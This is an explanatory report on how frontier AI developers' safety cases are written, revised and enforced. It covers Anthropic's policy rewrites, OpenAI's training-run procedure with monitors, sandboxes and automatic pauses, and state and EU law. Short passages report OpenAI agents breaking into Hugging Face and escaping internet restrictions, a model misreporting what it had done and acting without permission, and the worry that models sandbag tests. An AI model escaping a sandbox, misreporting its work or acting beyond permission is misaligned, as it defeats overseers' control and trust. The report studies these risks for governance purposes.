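# How a frontier AI developer's safety case is recorded, changed and enforced

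## What a safety case is and what would make it binding

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated activity in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations write them, usually because a regulator will not license the site without one. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, began adopting the idea in 2024. By November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had listed safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) among the new processes for its own models.

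A developer can write an excellent safety case and then ignore it, because the definition of a safety case doesn't require the developer to keep the safeguards it has described or to tell anyone when the system changes. People disagree about what could bind developers to their safety cases, and whether anything should.

### Claim, argument, evidence

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a February 2025 post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a safety case as having three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the evidence to the claim. AISI is a government body that tests frontier models, and it was called the AI Safety Institute until that month.

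The argument is the part that developers most easily leave out. It has to explain why the test results and safety practices add up to enough safety, so a folder of results or a checklist of good practices is not a safety case on its own. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that the reader should presume the system unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly otherwise. They count four components instead of three because they split the claim into an objective (how safe) and a scope (under which conditions).

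Their paper sketches a safety case for an imaginary model. Anyone with a free online account can use the model, and a second AI system monitors it and flags suspected misuse to staff. The claim is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model could not do that much harm even if it tried, because the harm would take certain dangerous capabilities and the model falls short of a red line for each. As evidence, the developer would supply capability test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points), the record of the expert consultation that set the red lines, and a forecast of how much more capable the model might become after release.

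Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not vouch for it, but it shows where the difficulty lies. Nobody can measure a one-in-ten-million annual probability by running tests on a model, so the developer has to infer from the model's failure on these tests that the risk is below that figure. A competent reviewer would question that inference most closely. AISI's post listed quantifying confidence in an argument as an open problem, along with the worry that a future model might deliberately underperform when tested.

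The sketch also has an expiry condition. The claim holds only while improvement stays within a margin that covers a year of gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus an allowance for further training. Past that margin, the developer must write a new case.

### Neighbouring documents

Frontier developers publish several other safety documents, which are easy to confuse. The developer's own staff write the four below.

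| Document | What it covers | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | One system or activity, and why it is safe enough | A reviewer, then whoever makes the decision: management, a board or a regulator |
| Safety framework | Standing policy for all the developer's frontier models: which risks it tests for and which safeguards each level of risk requires | Staff who apply it, governments, the public |
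| System card | One model at release: its abilities, test results and safeguards | Users, researchers, journalists |
| Risk report | The developer's assessment of the risks from its models at a given date | The board, governments, the public |

In practice, safety cases overlap with other kinds of documents. A risk report that presents an argument for a conclusion about a particular model is close to a safety case, whatever its title.

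The relation between a safety case and the developer's framework matters most for whether the case is binding. A developer could base its safety case on its framework by showing that a model stays under every danger threshold the framework sets. But as Buhl and colleagues point out, this only shows that the developer followed its framework. The thresholds may be in the wrong place, so to complete the safety case the developer must also explain why a model under them is safe enough to release.

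AISI's post describes how a safety case should be reviewed. A writer sends it to a red team, which either returns it with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. In early 2025, the post predicted that safety cases would mostly inform decisions inside companies and might later be shared and published.

### Versions, changes and approvals

Developers keep changing the systems their safety cases describe, so a reader needs to know which version a case was written for. Other industries have terms for this, which the plans of a house can illustrate.

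An architect's drawings go through several dated versions. The set on file when building starts is the baseline, and any later alteration to it, such as moving the staircase, is a change. The approved basis is only the part of the drawings that the building inspector relied on in giving consent, such as the load-bearing walls and the fire exit. It stays in force until someone changes it by the set procedure. Blocking the fire exit is a deviation if the builder must do it for a week and records it with an end date, but a breach if the builder tells nobody.

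In the imaginary AI case above, a reviewer who allowed the release would have relied on the monitoring system, the red lines and the margin for improvement, so those belong to the approved basis. If the monitor were down for two days, with the downtime recorded and a substitute in place, that could count as a deviation. Connecting the model to a new tool would be a change, and somebody would have to decide whether the old argument still covers it. This decision is called screening, and it is the first step in change control. A baseline does not require a regulator or anyone's approval, but without a baseline neither the developer nor an outsider can say with confidence what has changed.

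### Four senses of "binding"

People use "binding" for at least four arrangements, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. The imaginary case has a line about an AI system that watches for misuse. The arrangements are easier to tell apart if we suppose that the developer switches this monitor off to save money.

If a commitment in a safety case is only a company's internal rule, an employee who breaks it without permission answers to a manager, and management can rewrite the rule whenever it likes. Much of OpenAI's practice at the end of 2026 looks like this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September that the company now formulates explicit safety cases before large runs of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks), according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. In November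 OpenAI said that it requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and again before outside release. It added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, wording that allows this further review but does not require it.

A developer that makes its promise publicly can be criticised for breaking it. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a set of "voluntary commitments", reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI were among them, and the UK government's page of the same title records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The signatories undertook to publish a safety framework,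 to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. However, the companies reserved the right to change their approach, provided they said so publicly and gave reasons, and the text contains no penalty. A developer bound only by these commitments could switch off the monitor, publish an explanation and accept the criticism.

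Under the third arrangement, the law requires a developer to follow its own document. If the developer switches off the monitor while the published text still describes it as running, that is a violation the state can act on. However, the developer chose the words and could have left the monitor out. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, is the leading American law of this type. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the division of labour, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the power to verify their claims.

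A law like this covers only some of a developer's documents and activities. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with Californian and EU requirements. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The processes in the new framework apply to models the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. That wording seems to largely exclude a safety case for a training run, written before any deployment of the model.

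Last, a safety case can be a condition of permission to operate. Under this arrangement, usually called permissioning, an activity may not start or continue without a regulator's consent, which is based on the safety case. Switching off the monitor removes part of what the regulator relied on, so the developer needs fresh consent or has to stop. Buhl and colleagues cite nuclear power, petrochemical installations and railways as examples. AISI has not asked for such a power over AI. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI wrote that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and hopes instead to help establish good practice that might later inform formal standards.

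### How the idea reached AI developers

The Seoul signatories promised frameworks, and their text never uses the term "safety case". METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, had introduced the concept of such frameworks in 2023, and they were already spreading by the time of the Seoul promise. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published examples. Two of the early ones pointed towards safety cases for more capable models. Anthropic's mentioned "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's mentioned a "safety case with red team validation".

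AISI announced a safety-case programme in August 2024. It reasoned that models were still weak, and that capability tests are enough as long as a model cannot do a given kind of severe harm. Once a model can, the developer needs another argument that it is safe, and AISI thought nobody yet knew how to make one for risks such as loss of human control. It therefore set out to publish sketches, which are best guesses at how an argument for a particular safety method would go, so that others could criticise them. Its partners included two frontier developers and the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

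*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, November 2024) was the first product and dealt with present models. It showed how to argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability by breaking that claim into narrower claims until each was specific enough to support with evidence. AISI's *Safety Cases* page lists later work on keeping an untrusted model under control, on training methods that set AI systems to debate one another, and, from June 2025, on safeguards against misuse. In February 2025, AISI's staff wrote that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases" for frontier systems, because the robust arguments did not exist.

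In October 2024, Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, set out a general argument for using safety cases. They say that writing down the argument that a system is safe exposes gaps in it and shows which other parts fail when one piece of evidence does. They also argue for using safety cases in regulation, by comparing them with fixed rules. A regulator who writes detailed rules for frontier AI has to know which precautions work, and at present hardly anyone does. Rules are also slow to change. Developers hold most of the relevant knowledge, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on them, and there are few enough developers that a regulator could review each case properly.

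They concede that fixed rules are easier for outsiders to scrutinise and for officials to enforce consistently. Reviewing a safety case depends on judgement, so a poor case could pass or a regulator could do a company favours. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make anything safer, although practitioners mostly believe in them. Their argument does not lead directly to licensing. They also consider only requiring developers to hand the case to government, which would have no power to penalise them or block a release, and using the case after an accident to judge whether the developer had been negligent.

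Most of this work concerned deployment. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still defined safety cases as arguments about whether a system is safe to deploy, and called the debate over them for frontier AI nascent. In July, during an evaluation that involved no public release, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI did not say in that sentence who would impose the requirement. It set out first guidelines for the documentation, but full safety cases remained an "aspirational north star".

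### Where the disagreement lies

Four answers to that are in play.

- Developers should own their safety cases and revise them as they learn, because they know the systems best and the methods are still changing.
- The law should hold developers to what they publish, so that a company may choose its words but may not disregard them.
- A regulator should approve the safety case before the activity begins, and should have to agree to any important change.
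- Binding safety cases reward paperwork, because a company that faces penalties over a document will write it to pass review and not to find out what is dangerous.

People who hold these views disagree about which statements in a safety case count as commitments. A long safety case mixes commitments with descriptions, so a developer could read "an AI system monitors use" as a description of current practice while a regulator reads it as a commitment. They also disagree about which changes need review before they take effect. Sending every change to an outside reviewer would nearly halt development, but a developer that screens its own changes decides which ones anyone else reviews.

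Outsiders can check a safety case only against the evidence the company lets them see. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors whose work it described as "complementing our safety cases". Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the step but argued that it fell short of the access Altman had pledged. After a breach, a developer in sole charge of its safety case can correct the text and carry on, whereas one that needs a regulator's consent may have to stop work until it gets that consent back.

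## The view that developers should own and revise their safety cases

Supporters of this view base their argument on how little anyone knows about the risks. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework, made this argument in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He contrasted AI with industries that can assess their risks rigorously. Analysts of American nuclear plants quantify the risk from a limited set of events that could damage a reactor core, and drug companies run trials that measure effects on predefined indicators of health.

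A developer that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has nothing comparable. It would need to know which steps of the work AI can speed up, for which weapons and which kinds of people, and by how much. It would also need to know what stops those people from coaxing help out of the model or stealing its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Nobody has past incidents to count, because the worry is about models that don't exist yet. Karnofsky thought that well-grounded answers might come only after dangerous models did, and that mature risk management could take decades.

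Karnofsky disagreed both with people who would delay AI development until then and with people who would delay regulation. He thought neither was realistic, given how long the wait could be. He proposed that companies treat risk management the way they treat their products, by putting out a rough version, using it and fixing the problems they find. His main example was the if-then commitment, a developer's promise to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. He called such promises a sort of "minimum viable product", and noted that Google DeepMind had described its own 2024 framework as exploratory.

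Karnofsky accepted that documents written this way will be under-explained and will keep changing. He suggested that critics focus less on the documents' lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises them, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them. He was writing about frameworks, but the argument also applies to safety cases, which depend on the same young science.

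Sam Altman made a related argument in September 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote that the older frameworks had served their purpose but dealt mainly with deploying finished models, and that developers now needed tools for models still in development. He would welcome a federal framework but saw no need to wait for one. Developers have the advantage of speed. OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training less than three months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and most legislatures could not have acted that quickly.

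### Anthropic's third policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and has revised it repeatedly. The largest revision, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced that version.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set thresholds of dangerous capability and attached a package of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), to each. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold, it would pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes what changed.

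| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of dangerous models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Removed |
| Written argument that risks are acceptable | An "affirmative case" once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A "strong argument", recommended to the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
| Security against theft by states | Commitment for a later capability level | Recommendation to the whole industry |
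| ASL-3 safeguards, already in place | Commitment with an escape clause | Commitment whatever competitors do |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, never clearly defined | Public roadmap of specific goals, which do not bind the company |
| Risk assessment | System cards | System cards, plus a risk report every three to six months that also covers some internal models |

Williams and Freund write mostly about the pause, but the affirmative case matters more here because it is a safety case under another name. Anthropic had promised to write one when a model could "fully automate" the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, but it withdrew that promise. The remaining threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Even at that threshold, Anthropic only recommends that developers make a strong argument, though its risk reports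 may contain some of the same analysis.

The old commitments were also weaker than they looked. A clause in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic greatly widened this exception in the second version. It could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, although it said it would then press the US government to act.

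Before Version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard that it can adopt at comparable cost.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. The first is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful ones. The second is that when test results are ambiguous and crossing a threshold would mean costly new safeguards or a halt, everyone at the company has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. If they do, the company gives a misleading picture of the risk. Weakening the link between the finding and these consequences makes it easier for staff to be honest.

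This argument has some merit, but it applies to any rule with consequences, including a regulator's. Loosening the link also makes the honest answer less valuable, since a finding that a model is dangerous is useful mainly because somebody then acts on it.

Under version 3.0, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who choose some of the directors, must approve the risk report if Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. An independent reviewer examines a report only if the model is "highly capable", which Williams and Freund call a very high bar, and if Anthropic judges that it has redacted the report significantly. A third party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

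### How GovAI's researchers changed their minds

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0 because they thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny and possibly regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning. If the company concludes in a risk report that the risk is too high and deploys anyway, that will not have the same effect.

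They came to view the change more favorably after comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but then it would have been tempted to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also valued the risk reports, in which Anthropic has to explain why it decided to proceed, including with some models it uses only internally. No other frontier developer did that in a structured way.

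They still worried that other companies might copy the loosening without the added openness. They also thought Anthropic could have made easy promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

### Who amends the policy

Under the second version of the policy, from October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, proposed changes. The board approved them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic promised to update the public text before a change took effect and to record the differences in a changelog. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still has a changelog, with dates going back to the first version.

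Anthropic has since revised its policy more often. It issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, five weeks after 3.0, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Both follow the same order as 3.0, with recommendations for the industry first, then the roadmap, the risk reports and governance.

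Anthropic therefore does well on Karnofsky's test for how often it revises its policy, but less well for how it explains the changes. In version 3.0 it removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations without giving a reason in the policy. Williams and Freund could only guess that Anthropic no longer thought these risks likely to lead to catastrophe.

An amendment from May 2025 shows how little the procedure can prevent. On 14 May, Anthropic adopted version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the model's weights. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute so that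 the company could meet it.

One reply is that such a policy is useful for transparency even if it cannot bind the company. Greenblatt could make his complaint because he had two dated texts to compare. A company with no published standard could have made the same choice without outsiders noticing. Publishing a policy is therefore worthwhile, but people still have little reason to rely on it. The episode also complicates Karnofsky's point about hard triggers, because a company under pressure can change the requirement as well as distort the test result.

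### OpenAI's procedure for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 come closer to a working procedure for safety cases. They cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The steps below follow 卜's account in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

1. Before a frontier run starts or continues, OpenAI prepares a safety case. It covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox (the sealed environment in which the model runs) contains the model, and how monitors would catch what gets through.
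2. Another team member writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the research head or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, monitors raise priority alerts. If nobody acknowledges an alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
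5. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it holds.
6. If someone finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI immediately activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The automatic pause is well designed because the run stops unless a person acts. In most companies, someone has to decide to stop a run, usually under deadline pressure. However, the pause only helps if the monitor detects the problem, and the run will continue if a person acknowledges an alert but wrongly dismisses it.

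The last step is a simple form of change control. Under it, the safety case is valid only while its assumptions hold, which is similar to the expiry condition in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. But it is rarely obvious that a new finding undermines the case. Somebody at OpenAI has to decide whether it does, and has the same reason to say "no" that Karnofsky worried about at Anthropic.

Many of OpenAI's other recommendations concern the quality of the evidence. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI wants developers to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it in training. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to produce it, and monitors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block progress. It recommends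 using write-once storage for records of what agents did, so that neither an agent nor a careless engineer can alter them before an investigation.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, the senior leader in charge of a run answers for its safety case in performance reviews. After a serious incident, OpenAI is to look for the cause, for example by repeating parts of the training with one element removed, and to publish its findings and operational improvements. It is also to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. OpenAI said in September that it was still implementing the guidelines and expected to change them in the following weeks.

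OpenAI said in its post of 18 November that some of this was already in use. It had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said it had rebuilt its research systems with sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate work from the real ones) and barriers that cut whole clusters off from the internet. To test these systems, it has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. It also said that it monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

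OpenAI has also stopped work when no law forced it to, which is probably the best evidence for the view. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the reasons in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

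The cancelled release is weaker evidence than it first seems. Altman treated it as a normal business decision, since the model would not have been good for users. When safety and product quality both favor withholding a model, a company's restraint doesn't reveal much about what it would do if they conflicted. The September pause is better evidence, because OpenAI says that it lost ground to competitors as a result. But the pause came only after an agent had got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

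### One company in every role

The main objection to this view is that the same company writes, approves and amends the safety case. OpenAI gives vetoes to three of its own managers, each of whom can stop a run. This is better than letting a single executive decide, but the company can remove the vetoes it created. thezvi wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power is not confined to one level of management. He thought the guidelines, if fully implemented, would be far ahead of current practice but would still not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

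The written dissent has a similar weakness, since its author is an employee. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in 2026. They had raised concerns inside the company about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control. OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't settle who is right, and the case does not prove that OpenAI punishes dissent, but it may still discourage colleagues from writing a candid one.

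Anthropic's arrangements have the same gap. Williams and Freund observed that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is in effect "grading its own homework". Both companies have begun to let in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access to internal systems, but being able to inspect a safety case does not give an evaluator the power to approve or refuse it.

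Revision can also reduce trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treated the February rewrite as Anthropic breaking its word, and noted that Karnofsky, who argued for the change, had not been at the company when it made the commitments. Williams and Freund were more forgiving, but they agreed that many people had understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. This makes early release and iteration awkward, because people generally expect a promise to stay the same, even if they expect software to change between versions. A developer could avoid much of this problem by marking from the start which parts of its safety case it means to keep.

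### Rivals and shared thresholds

Supporters of this view reply that a company that binds itself alone can lose its lead to one that doesn't, and that a less careful company then releases the same dangerous model. Anthropic gave this as its main justification for version 3.0. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but conclude that a company that believes no company can risk moving first should push hard for rules that apply to everyone, which Anthropic had been slow to do.

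OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026 by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, takes up the same problem. They complain of making large safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and give the September pause as an example. They propose two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI systems can surpass people, which could move as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traced the proposal to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

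OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower figure means a better model. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

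This would require every developer to have a safety case before moving to the next level of capability, so careful developers would be at much less of a disadvantage. But it would also bring back the hard trigger that Karnofsky wanted to soften, and developers would again be under pressure to find that their models fall just below the threshold.

Perplexity may not hold up well under that pressure. The figure depends on the test text and on how each model splits text into pieces. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that Pachocki himself concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI has published its own models' improvement on the measure,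 but it calculated the figures with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

InfoCom also noted that OpenAI does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could at least agree on one way to calculate the number. Each developer will decide for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient until someone outside the companies can refuse it permission to cross a threshold.

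## The view that law should hold developers to what they publish

Legislators can bind developers to their safety documents without deciding which safeguards the documents should contain. They can require a company to write down how it handles severe risks, publish the text, follow it, explain any changes and not mislead people about it. To enforce such a law, officials mainly have to compare what the company did with what it wrote, which is much easier than working out which precautions a frontier model needs.

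Supporters of this view can accept most of what Karnofsky wrote about the immature science, because developers still choose their own safeguards and revise them as they learn. The state can fine a company that doesn't follow what it has published. The law also applies to companies that would rather publish nothing. When publication is voluntary, a developer that makes detailed promises opens itself to criticism that a rival can avoid by publishing nothing.

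California's legislators expressed a similar concern in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They noted that the major developers already published frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. They also wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", though the Act does not require any particular level of care.

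### What each law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Much of the amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats SB 53 word for word. Both laws place their heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

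In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, which it calls systemic. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to do this, in a safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is optional and that providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. It gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the rules for these models.

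| Step | California | New York | EU, for signatories of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes | A framework on ten subjects, and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model it deploys | The same, with the framework "in detail" | A "state-of-the-art" framework, and a Model Report for each model |
| Who sees it | The public, with redactions. Summaries of risks from internal use go to the state in confidence | The same | The Commission's AI Office, which sees the framework unredacted |
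| Review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
| Amending the framework | New text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | The same | Changelog, version number and date for every update. The AI Office gets access within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

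The EU penalty comes from Article 101 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024. The Commission can also demand information, examine a model and have it recalled. SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide for fines but give nobody the power to stop a release.

California and New York mostly ask developers to describe what they do. The ten subjects include the developer's danger thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, its use of outside assessors and its decisions to deploy a model. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe in detail how it "handles" each one. New York's wording may give the attorney general a better argument against a vague text. But neither state sets a minimum standard, so a company could choose very high danger thresholds and still comply.

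The Code requires more. A signatory must define tiers of risk, justify its criteria for accepting a risk and outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. In its regular review, it must record any times it did not follow its own framework, give the reasons, and plan remedies if this might happen again. The state laws do not require this self-reporting.

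Under all three regimes, the documents closest to a safety case are those about particular models. The American transparency reports summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer must issue a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, but its own framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial. California and New York therefore let each company write its own rule for which modifications require a new report, provided it publishes the rule.

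OpenAI says that, under the Code, it will do a new risk assessment and update a model's Model Report if it has reason to believe that the basis for considering the model's risks acceptable has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or integrations that increase the risk, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to the expiry condition in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

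The regimes also differ in the record of changes they require. The Code's changelog should show how, why and when a framework changed. The state laws require the new text and a justification, but they don't mention version numbers or require companies to keep the old text online. The justification is due only for a "material modification". California's law does not define that term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer makes the first judgement about whether it owes the public an explanation.

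California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, also allows developers to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

### Registration and fines

New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years or whenever the information materially changes. This resembles licensing, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and contains nothing about safety. The companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false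 statement.

New York may still develop more oversight than California. The Act creates an office, now called DIGIT, within the Department of Financial Services and lets it write further rules, including one requiring companies to submit their frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review those frameworks. The reviewers could tell a company that its framework is weak, but nothing in the Act lets them reject it. A similar Illinois law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits.

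The maximum fines in both states are small for the companies concerned. A million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could be fined. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million. California legislators cut their state's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by a committee of the State Assembly. New York's amendment reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

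Neither Act explains how to count violations. If a developer leaves a promised monitor off for a month while running three models, that could be one violation, three or ninety. In each state, only the attorney general can bring a case, so enforcement also depends on that office's interest and staff. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

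### Broken promises as deception

American law offered a way to enforce companies' promises long before these statutes. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A similar case against an AI developer would allege roughly that the company told the public that a monitor watches for misuse, that customers took this into account, and that the company had switched the monitor off.

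Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does.

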